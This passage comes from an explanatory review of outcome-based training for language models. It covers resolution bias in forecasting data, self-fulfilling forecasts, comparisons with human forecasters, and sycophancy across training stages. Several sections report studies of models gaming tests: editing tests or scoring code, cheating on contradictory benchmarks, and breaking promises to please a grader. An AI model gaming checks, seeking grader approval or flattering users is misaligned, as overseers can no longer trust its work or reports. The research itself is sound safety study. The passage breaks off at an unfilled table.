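Training only on resolved questions can bias a model even if every recorded outcome is correct. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the months. At the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all "yes", and the rest are still open. A model trained on those 15 would learn to say "yes" to everything. In a 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions that were originally due to close by the time they collected the data. However, they describe this step only for the test set.

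Questions written from news reports have a related bias. For example, a question about who will become prime minister, written from an article announcing the appointment, presupposes that someone will be appointed. The 2026 experiment also excluded questions that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. Users will also ask about vague and disputed events, so training covers only part of the target (Hogarth's case C).

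The need to wait for outcomes further limits which questions can be used for training. The questions in the 2026 experiment resolved within days or weeks, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on a live stream of questions as they resolve, which prevents leaks but delays feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sometimes uses prediction market prices instead of outcomes, to approximate the unknown true probability. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single result. But it reflects traders' opinions, so a model trained to match it will also learn their mistakes.

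People sometimes act on a forecast in a way that prevents them from seeing the outcome. If a model gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of repaying and the bank refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The manager who never saw how rejected applicants would have performed had the same problem. The training experiments in this section avoided it by using public events, which resolve whether or not anyone acts on the model's advice, so their results are weaker evidence about training a model to advise on decisions.

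### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose savers withdraw their money when a trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, so that a forecast of q makes the probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. Only a forecast of 50% is then calibrated, and its average Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the probability of failure to 90%, and a forecast of 0% lowers it to 10%. Both have an average penalty of 0.10. The calibrated forecast has the worst average score because the part of the penalty that comes from chance now depends on the forecast.

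A proper scoring rule is therefore not enough if the model can influence the event. Training on past events removes the incentive to do so, since the outcome was settled before the model made its forecast. Live training prevents the answer from leaking, which is a risk with past events, but the model may be able to affect the outcome. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future work. For most questions the danger is probably small, since a little-known model's forecast won't change an election, but it grows as more people act on the forecasts.

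### How current models compare with expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on some tests. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots can't see. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer 2026 tournament they scored −0.26, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individual professionals still took the top four places.

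ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the questions the humans and the AI systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in it because it sells human forecasts.

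Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see an earlier market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none clearly beat it. That price was ten days newer than the one forecasters had seen, but about three quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than the older price either. On a scale where always answering 50% would score 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

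These rankings can't show how much training on resolved events helps. Cassi, the top system on ForecastBench in July, combines several models with searches for recent news, and the bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used commercial models in a similar way. The scores also combine calibration with discrimination, so a system could match the experts' overall score but be less well calibrated.

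## When tests and answer checkers can be gamed

An AI agent writing software can sometimes change the tests that score its work. Even when it can't, it can game a test that doesn't require doing what the developer wanted. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, its programs convinced human judges more often but were hardly any more likely to work. Earning a high reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure is called reward hacking.

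### How checks fail

If a test accepts some wrong answers, training makes the model more likely to give them, along with the right ones. Even a sound test can fail if the model can alter it, which is a risk when an agent can access the files containing the tests or the scoring code. Reward models can score unusual replies wrongly, and strong optimisation steers the model toward replies that they score too highly.

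Different faults need different fixes. Adding test cases helps when a test is incomplete, but if the model can edit the test files, they also need to be locked. A flawed reward model needs more or better comparisons, or training that stops sooner.

A flawed test can also harm calibration, even under a proper scoring rule. If 90% of a model's programs pass the test but only 60% work, and the model can't tell which will pass, it scores best on average by stating 90% confidence in each one, which overstates how often the programs work by 30 percentage points.

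### Overoptimising a learned reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. It ranked 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from most of these rankings. The researchers then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to measure the true reward.

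The small models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed the curve

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows slowly as N increases. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the true reward is 0.64 when N is 4 and peaks at 1 when N is about 150. Searching further makes the chosen reply worse, and the true reward falls to 0.66 when N is 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula based on results for N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(a − b ln d).

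Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

expected gain in true reward = gain in measured reward × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, half of every measured gain is real. The true reward then rises more slowly than the measured one, but it never falls. The fall therefore points to some other kind of error, such as one that grows as replies become less like those in the comparisons.

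Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model only had an effect like stopping training early, and did not improve the true reward for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

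The "true" reward in this experiment came from another model, so the curves show what happens when one model imperfectly copies another's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

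### Frontier models and scoring code

Capable models have also found ways to game programs that run tests, even though these programs don't have a reward model's biases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that altered tests or scoring code, or obtained the answer used to check their work.

An early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made weaknesses easier to find and also given it the idea of looking for them. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different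 software, so seeing the scoring function may not explain the whole difference.

These rates could be too low. METR looked for implausibly high scores in one collection and used another model to flag suspicious runs in the other, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other found.

Misunderstanding the task can't explain all of this behaviour. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research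 that had real consequences, o3 still planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs, although METR acknowledges the scenario was somewhat contrived.

The models received no training reward from METR's scores, so they had probably learned to cheat earlier, though the results don't identify which training tasks taught them to. More recent models still cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same agent setup.

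### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary task, it can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in two established coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. One version alters a single expected result, and another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The researchers told models to follow the specification when the tests conflicted with it, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. The pass rate was therefore also the cheating rate, and the ideal score was zero.

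On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests conflicted. It cheated only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result. More capable models generally cheated more on the software project tasks, but newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Instructions had a large effect in some settings. The table shows how the cheating rate changed on tasks with conflicting tests.

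| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From loose to strict instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| From loose to strict instructions | Short problems | o3 | Above 85% → 33% |
| From loose to strict instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| From loose to strict instructions | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
| Adding an option to flag a faulty task | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
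| Adding an option to flag a faulty task | Software projects | o3 | 49% → 12% |
| Allowing repeated attempts with feedback | Software projects | Average of all models | 33% → 38% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest instructions told it to follow the specification and pass every test. It couldn't do both, so some of the cheating under that wording may have been a reasonable guess about which demand mattered more. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time on short problems even when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests.

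Letting a model flag a faulty task is much like letting it answer "I don't know". Without that option, a model that follows the specification can only fail. Likewise, in training with a pass-or-fail reward, an honest report that a test is broken earns 0 unless the developer gives credit for it. However, the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models.

Hiding the tests also reduced cheating to almost zero, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. It curbed cheating especially well in Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that passed a faulty test in other ways.

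### Repairing the signal during training

These changes affected finished models. During training, developers can have another model check for cheating and subtract reward when it finds some. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89% of successful cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects. Cheating that the monitor missed would keep its full reward, so training would favour the kinds that are hardest to detect. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function, then fixing them, instead of punishing the model. This takes more work but makes the reward signal harder to game.

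Faults left in tests and answer checkers can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that reward hacking during training can lead to wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe this as misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, and suggest that the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

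Inoculation prompting can weaken this effect. Developers train the model with prompts that request or permit the behaviour they expect the faulty reward to encourage. A model that takes a permitted shortcut is following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to disobey. The method helps only partly, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models still generalised badly.

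*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason why such framing might work. It argues that training constrains a model's actions more tightly than its motives, because several motives can lead to the same rewarded action. A model might pass a test because it wants to help the user, follows instructions or wants a high score, and it gets the same reward in each case. This could also explain why telling o3 not to cheat had so little effect in METR's runs, since those instructions came after training, when the habit already existed.

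### Learning what the grader wants

A model that has learned to pursue its grader's approval behaves normally when the grader's preferences match everyone else's. Højmark and colleagues call this pursuit of approval reward-seeking and designed a way to measure it. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies use the grader's preferred style, the grader influences the model more than the other authority does.

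Both sets of preferences are necessary. When the documents in early trials described only one authority, models inferred that others shared its preferences, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models can recognise the conflict between them as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

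The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they probably hadn't just become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

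Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
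|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke promises about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't create that behaviour, but their effect showed that it depended heavily on what the model believed its grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

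Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training by Redwood Research. On short programming problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than those cheats.

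The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work well. Still, RLVR may not always produce reward-seeking.

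### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for how training makes a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

Training on more kinds of task weakens narrow tricks, which leaves the general habit of working out what the grader wants with less competition. Suppose training has 10,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one gets 1,000 rounds of practice. With a thousand kinds, it gets ten. The general habit can help in all 10,000 rounds either way. But variety also helps other general skills, such as careful reasoning, so it doesn't alone determine which general strategy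 the model learns.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it was very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues' results are compatible with this prediction but don't test it, because the researchers followed a single run and didn't compare more and less varied training. If the prediction is right, developers face an awkward choice, because adding variety is also a standard way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

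A related theory applies directly to sycophancy. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't mention:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how a trait's average level changes under natural selection. When the equation is applied to a model's responses, s measures the trait in each response, and w is the response's new probability divided by its old one. Shapira and colleagues' formula for how sycophancy grows is a special case, in which s is agreement with a false view and w is e^(βr)/Z.

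Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer that the user attributed to another person. They then tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how often the model's answer changed to match when they changed the suggestion. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

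The model learned to defer because deferring raised its score on the training questions, even though the answer key was correct and the model couldn't alter it. With four options, a model that can't do the sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses and 50% of the time if it follows a suggestion that is right half the time. Suggestions that are right only 25% of the time would remove this advantage. A much larger model that can do the arithmetic would gain less by deferring, so the experiment shows that training with a correct answer key can produce deference, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

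### Sycophancy towards a machine, or a faulty specification?

One interpretation of these results is that a model that tailors its behavior to an automated grader is being sycophantic towards it. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader would reward, much as Tetlock's students adjusted their opinions to their listener. The other interpretation is that the developer specified the task badly and the model did what was rewarded, in which case a better check would remove the problem.

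Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which this disagreement tends to mix up. Reward hacking is an unintended action that earns a high reward, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known game-playing AI with no concept of a grader was reward hacking when it steered a boat in circles to collect points. A language model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it noticed a way to cheat but did the task properly because it decided the grader would probably catch the cheating.

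Faulty specifications explain reward hacking well. Cheating almost disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, and fixing a scoring error removes the reward for exploiting it. But a better check can't remove reward-seeking when an honest model and a reward-seeking one give the same answers, because both earn the same reward. The experiments on coding style are the clearest evidence that reward-seeking is a separate tendency, since choosing one kind of quotation mark over another exploits no fault in any test.

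Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes between training tasks that are easier and harder to hack. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests the model had been using that information to earn reward.

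Calling this sycophancy stretches the term, which normally refers to pleasing the user rather than the grader. A reward-seeking model has an incentive to flatter users if it predicts that its grader rewards user satisfaction, but to contradict mistaken users if it predicts that the grader rewards correct answers. In the second case, it could do well on a sycophancy test made of factual questions.

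## Whether models trained on outcomes flatter less

Training that checks answers against a key gives a model no credit for agreeing with a user who is wrong, so it seems reasonable to expect it to reduce sycophancy. A clean test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, reward one for approval and the other for correctness, and compare how they respond to mistaken users. Wen and colleagues came close to this test, but they measured whether people accepted the model's wrong answers. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, which would measure whether the model accepts users' wrong answers.

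The best substitutes are open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. RLVR usually comes last, after training on written examples and on preferences, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of those earlier stages. There is little evidence that RLVR makes these models less sycophantic.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three small open models. Two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, finish their training with RLVR. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when challenged on mathematical and medical questions. In the opinion test, a user describes their beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions, so a neutral model would agree with the user about 50% of the time.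 The third test, from *ELEPHANT* (2025), measures how often replies to requests for advice validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing of the problem.

| Test | Model | Base | After written examples | After preferences | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
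| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Sycophancy rose during RLVR in five of the six rows, though four of the six changes were smaller than 2 percentage points. The important exception is OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by almost 12 points. The test results don't show which tasks or rewards in that stage were responsible. A stage called RLVR can also include rewards that don't come from an answer key.

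Yang and colleagues instead conclude from their results that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. Across all three models, the version trained only on written examples was on average about as sycophantic as the finished one. Training on written examples also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did. But many of the written examples came from commercial models that had been through preference training themselves, so approval may have shaped the data indirectly.

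Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They chose 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then used 11 different ways of telling each model it was wrong. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after training on written examples and 32% of the time after preference training. The rate stayed about the same after RLVR.

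People's approval can't directly explain that jump, because people didn't choose the preferred replies. For almost half of the pairs, the developers labelled a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give way under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. The full preference data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected the model, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. OLMo 3 therefore seems to have learned to give in from many small differences between the two models' replies.

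Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 give way more often and Tülu 3 slightly less often. Yao and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 gave way most after training on written examples. The type of training is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on sycophancy, which depends heavily on the data.

### Different training from the same base

Some developers train several models from the same base, so differences between those models can't come from the base. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) compares OLMo 3's ordinary assistant, Instruct, with its reasoning model, Think. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on each question themselves, so that every version started from the same answer. They then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made a neutral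 remark.

Under pressure, the base model dropped its verdict on short moral dilemmas 54 percentage points more often. Further training made this increase smaller in Instruct and larger in Think, by roughly 15 points or less. On factual claims, the increase was 39 points for the base model, 50 for Instruct and 68 for Think. In the larger 32-billion-parameter versions, the three differed little, at 35, 29 and 33 points.

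These figures neither support nor refute the idea that training a model to reason makes it less sycophantic. Huang and Cai made Think answer without writing out any reasoning, which is not how people use it. Both models had also been through preference training.

OLMo 3's developers also released versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without written examples or preference training. These come closest to models trained only on outcomes. Huang and Cai tested how well the base model's behaviour predicted which moral dilemmas each trained version would give way on, beyond what its behaviour without pressure predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the score was 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics and 0.91 for the one trained on code, but only 0.09 for Instruct and 0.04 for Think. In chat format, the mathematics and code scores were lower,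 at 0.76 and 0.58.

Training on mathematics or code therefore seems to have preserved much of the base model's pattern of giving way to users, as one would expect if the training problems contained no users to agree or disagree with. The scores might also be high because this training changed the model relatively little. They measure which questions a model gives way on, not how often it gives way.

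An average can hide large differences between models. In one dilemma, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When a user gave a contrary opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

### Reasoning models under pressure

Comparisons of finished models are more favourable to reasoning. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently less sycophantic than ordinary assistants. Ordinary assistants tended to accept a user's false or unethical assumption at once, while reasoning models gave in more gradually. They still failed sometimes, for example by offering an elaborate geopolitical explanation instead of rejecting the belief behind the question.

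However, models that start with less bias may not resist pressure any better. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models began with a weaker bias towards accepting claims as true, at 49.7% compared with 69.8% for other models. Pressure increased the bias by almost the same amount in both groups, 11.3 and 11.0 points. Reasoning models gave in slightly less often, 17.3% of the time compared with 21.5%, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.156).

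The same experiment tested two DeepSeek models that share a base model, the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary assistant V3. False pressure lowered R1's accuracy from 62.0% to 56.0% and V3's from 51.5% to 44.5%, so R1 lost nearly as much as V3. Most of the gap between them under pressure was already there without it, so comparing only their accuracy under pressure would overstate how much less sycophantic R1 is.

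Reasoning can also make sycophancy harder to notice. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final answers. But when models sided with the user, they sometimes justified it with calculation errors, inconsistent logic or one-sided arguments. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looked for sycophancy in the reasoning of five models that handle both images and text. Under pressure in a single message, sycophancy appeared in 61% of Mistral-Small-4's reasoning and 37% of Grok 4.2's. Under pressure over several messages, the rates were 57% and 11%, so longer pressure doesn't always have more effect.

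### Proving false theorems

Models trained on checked answers should do well at mathematics, since much of that training consists of mathematical problems. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested whether models would try to prove a false theorem because a user asked them to. They took problems from 2025 competitions, had a model change each one into a plausible false statement, and had a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad check the results. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.

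The final set had 504 problems. A reply counted as sycophantic if it tried to prove the false statement without noticing the flaw. All ten models had the largest reasoning budget available, but the best, GPT-5, produced a false proof 29.0% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so 70.2% of the time.

Models that solved more of the original problems tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62. Skill explains only part of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about 48% of the originals, but Gemini's rate of false proofs was 37.5%, little more than half of DeepSeek's.

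A model might offer a false proof because it defers to the user or because it can't detect the mistake. To help separate these causes, Petrov and colleagues grouped the problems that required a full proof according to whether the model had solved the original version.

| Model | False proofs when it solved the original | False proofs when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.6% | 46.8% |
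| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |

The paper describes the rate as substantially higher on unsolved problems for every model, but for GPT-OSS-120B the difference is less than one point. The middle column is the better evidence of sycophancy, because when a model can prove the true theorem, inability is a less likely explanation for its "proving" a false version.

Training on checked answers may even encourage this behaviour. If every training problem has a valid solution, a model is never rewarded for replying that the request is mistaken. AbstentionBench similarly found that RLVR made Tülu 3 less willing to abstain from answering most kinds of unanswerable question. Prompting and further training on suitable examples reduced the rate of false proofs but did not eliminate them. The false-proof results date from October 2025, and models have since become far better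 at mathematics, so current rates are probably lower, at least on problems of this difficulty.

### Sycophancy, confidence and calibration

If approval training causes both sycophancy and overconfidence, making a model more sycophantic might damage its calibration. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and the results show no clear damage. Sahoo then rescaled each version's confidence using 200 questions with known answers. After rescaling, the sycophantic version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions. Sahoo interprets the difference as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the original model, which had neither kind of training, had an ECE of 0.060 after the same correction, so the sycophantic version was better calibrated than the model it started from.

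The experiment also measured calibration only on plain questions, so it would have missed confident agreement with a mistaken user.

Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage multiplied a model's lead for its preferred answer over the next best by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. In the finished models, the typical probability of the preferred answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. This overconfidence made them look less sycophantic when the user included a suggestion with the question, but it also made their wrong answers harder to correct.

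High confidence did much less to stop models from adopting a user's wrong answer once they had already given their own. When the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, the further-trained models adopted it on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly if the sentence came before the question, and on 61 to 100% if it came after the model had answered. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers. Qwen2.5 was the exception, giving up only about a quarter of its most confident answers, so training can produce a model whose confidence affects whether it changes its answer.

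Making a model better calibrated on plain questions does not necessarily make it keep a justified answer when a user disagrees. Damani and colleagues found that a Brier reward improved calibration on several unfamiliar datasets, but none of those datasets included users pressing for a different answer.

### Training with users who make suggestions

Training against an answer key can directly discourage sycophancy if the questions include users' suggestions. But a reward of 1 for each correct answer also favours following the user whenever the user is more likely to be right than the model. Soubki and colleagues' very small model learned to defer in this way.

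If users in training are right 60% of the time, deferring to them lowers the model's expected score by 0.30 points on a question it would get right 90% of the time, and raises the score by 0.30 on one it would get right 30% of the time. The best policy is therefore to hold firm on easy questions and defer on hard ones. People did much the same in the line-up experiment by Baron and colleagues when the stakes were high.

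Deferring to users on hard questions is sensible if real users are as reliable as those in training. If real users are right only 20% of the time on such questions, deferring lowers the model's accuracy from 30% to 20%. This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense because the model learned correctly from accurate scores, but real users differ from those in training.

Outcome rewards can also reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compared several ways to do this. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final outcome did significantly better than training on written examples. A method that also optimised the reasoning did even better, improving truthful accuracy by 32 to 46% over the sycophantic baseline. Prompting the model to reason step by step sometimes made results worse, by up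 to 6.4%.

This account makes the contrast with OLMo 3 plausible. Ordinary RLVR rewards skill at mathematics or code, and a model may become more or less sycophantic as a side effect. Training aimed at reducing sycophancy can instead reward the model for keeping a correct answer when a user challenges it. This training would also need cases in which the user is right, or the model could earn full reward by ignoring every challenge.

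### Advice and research reports

Most personal advice has no answer key, so outcome training cannot directly discourage flattery in it. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy in advice rose sharply during training on written examples but barely changed during RLVR. *ELEPHANT* reports that preference datasets also reward sycophancy. Feng and colleagues found models more prone to sycophancy on subjective tasks than on objective ones.

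Part of the rise in measured flattery in advice after training on written examples may be ordinary politeness, which base models often lack. *FIGS* points out that *ELEPHANT*'s scorers record whether a reply validates the user or offers gentle suggestions, not whether that was appropriate. When the researchers wrote deliberately cold replies, these passed *ELEPHANT* but mostly failed a test of whether they gave users the validation they deserved.

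*ELEPHANT* also has a test that depends less on tone. It presents a dispute from one person's side, then from the other's, and measures how often the model clears both of blame. A model that does this is probably siding with whoever is speaking, and researchers can detect it without deciding who was right.

Even work with a measurable result can include a part that nobody scores. For example, a developer might ask a model to invent a better training method and write a report on it, but reward only the measured improvement. If the method achieves little, describing it as a success wouldn't lower the model's reward. Such an inflated report would be closer to overconfidence than to sycophancy, since the model wouldn't be endorsing a user's view.

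## Feedback for questions that have no checkable answer

Even when a program can measure whether a new training method works, someone has to judge whether the report on it is fair. Someone also has to judge most advice and analysis. Developers can't remove judgment from the training signal for this kind of work, but they can change what the judge knows and when the judge decides. Each change prevents some ways of winning undeserved approval but not others.

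### Rating advice after its consequences

A shopper who has just heard that a television has an 8K screen will probably rate the conversation highly, but may feel differently after unpacking the television. Liang and colleagues therefore delay the rating until the shopper has seen how the purchase turned out.

Letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and unethical, so Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) simulates the results. After each conversation, a simulated shopper decides whether to buy something. A language model then supplies the outcome, such as whether the television really has an 8K screen, and the shopper gives feedback knowing this outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so false promises can't improve it.

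The researchers also tested the method on 200 people, who shopped with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B in ten scenarios. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and then rated their satisfaction again. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

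| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
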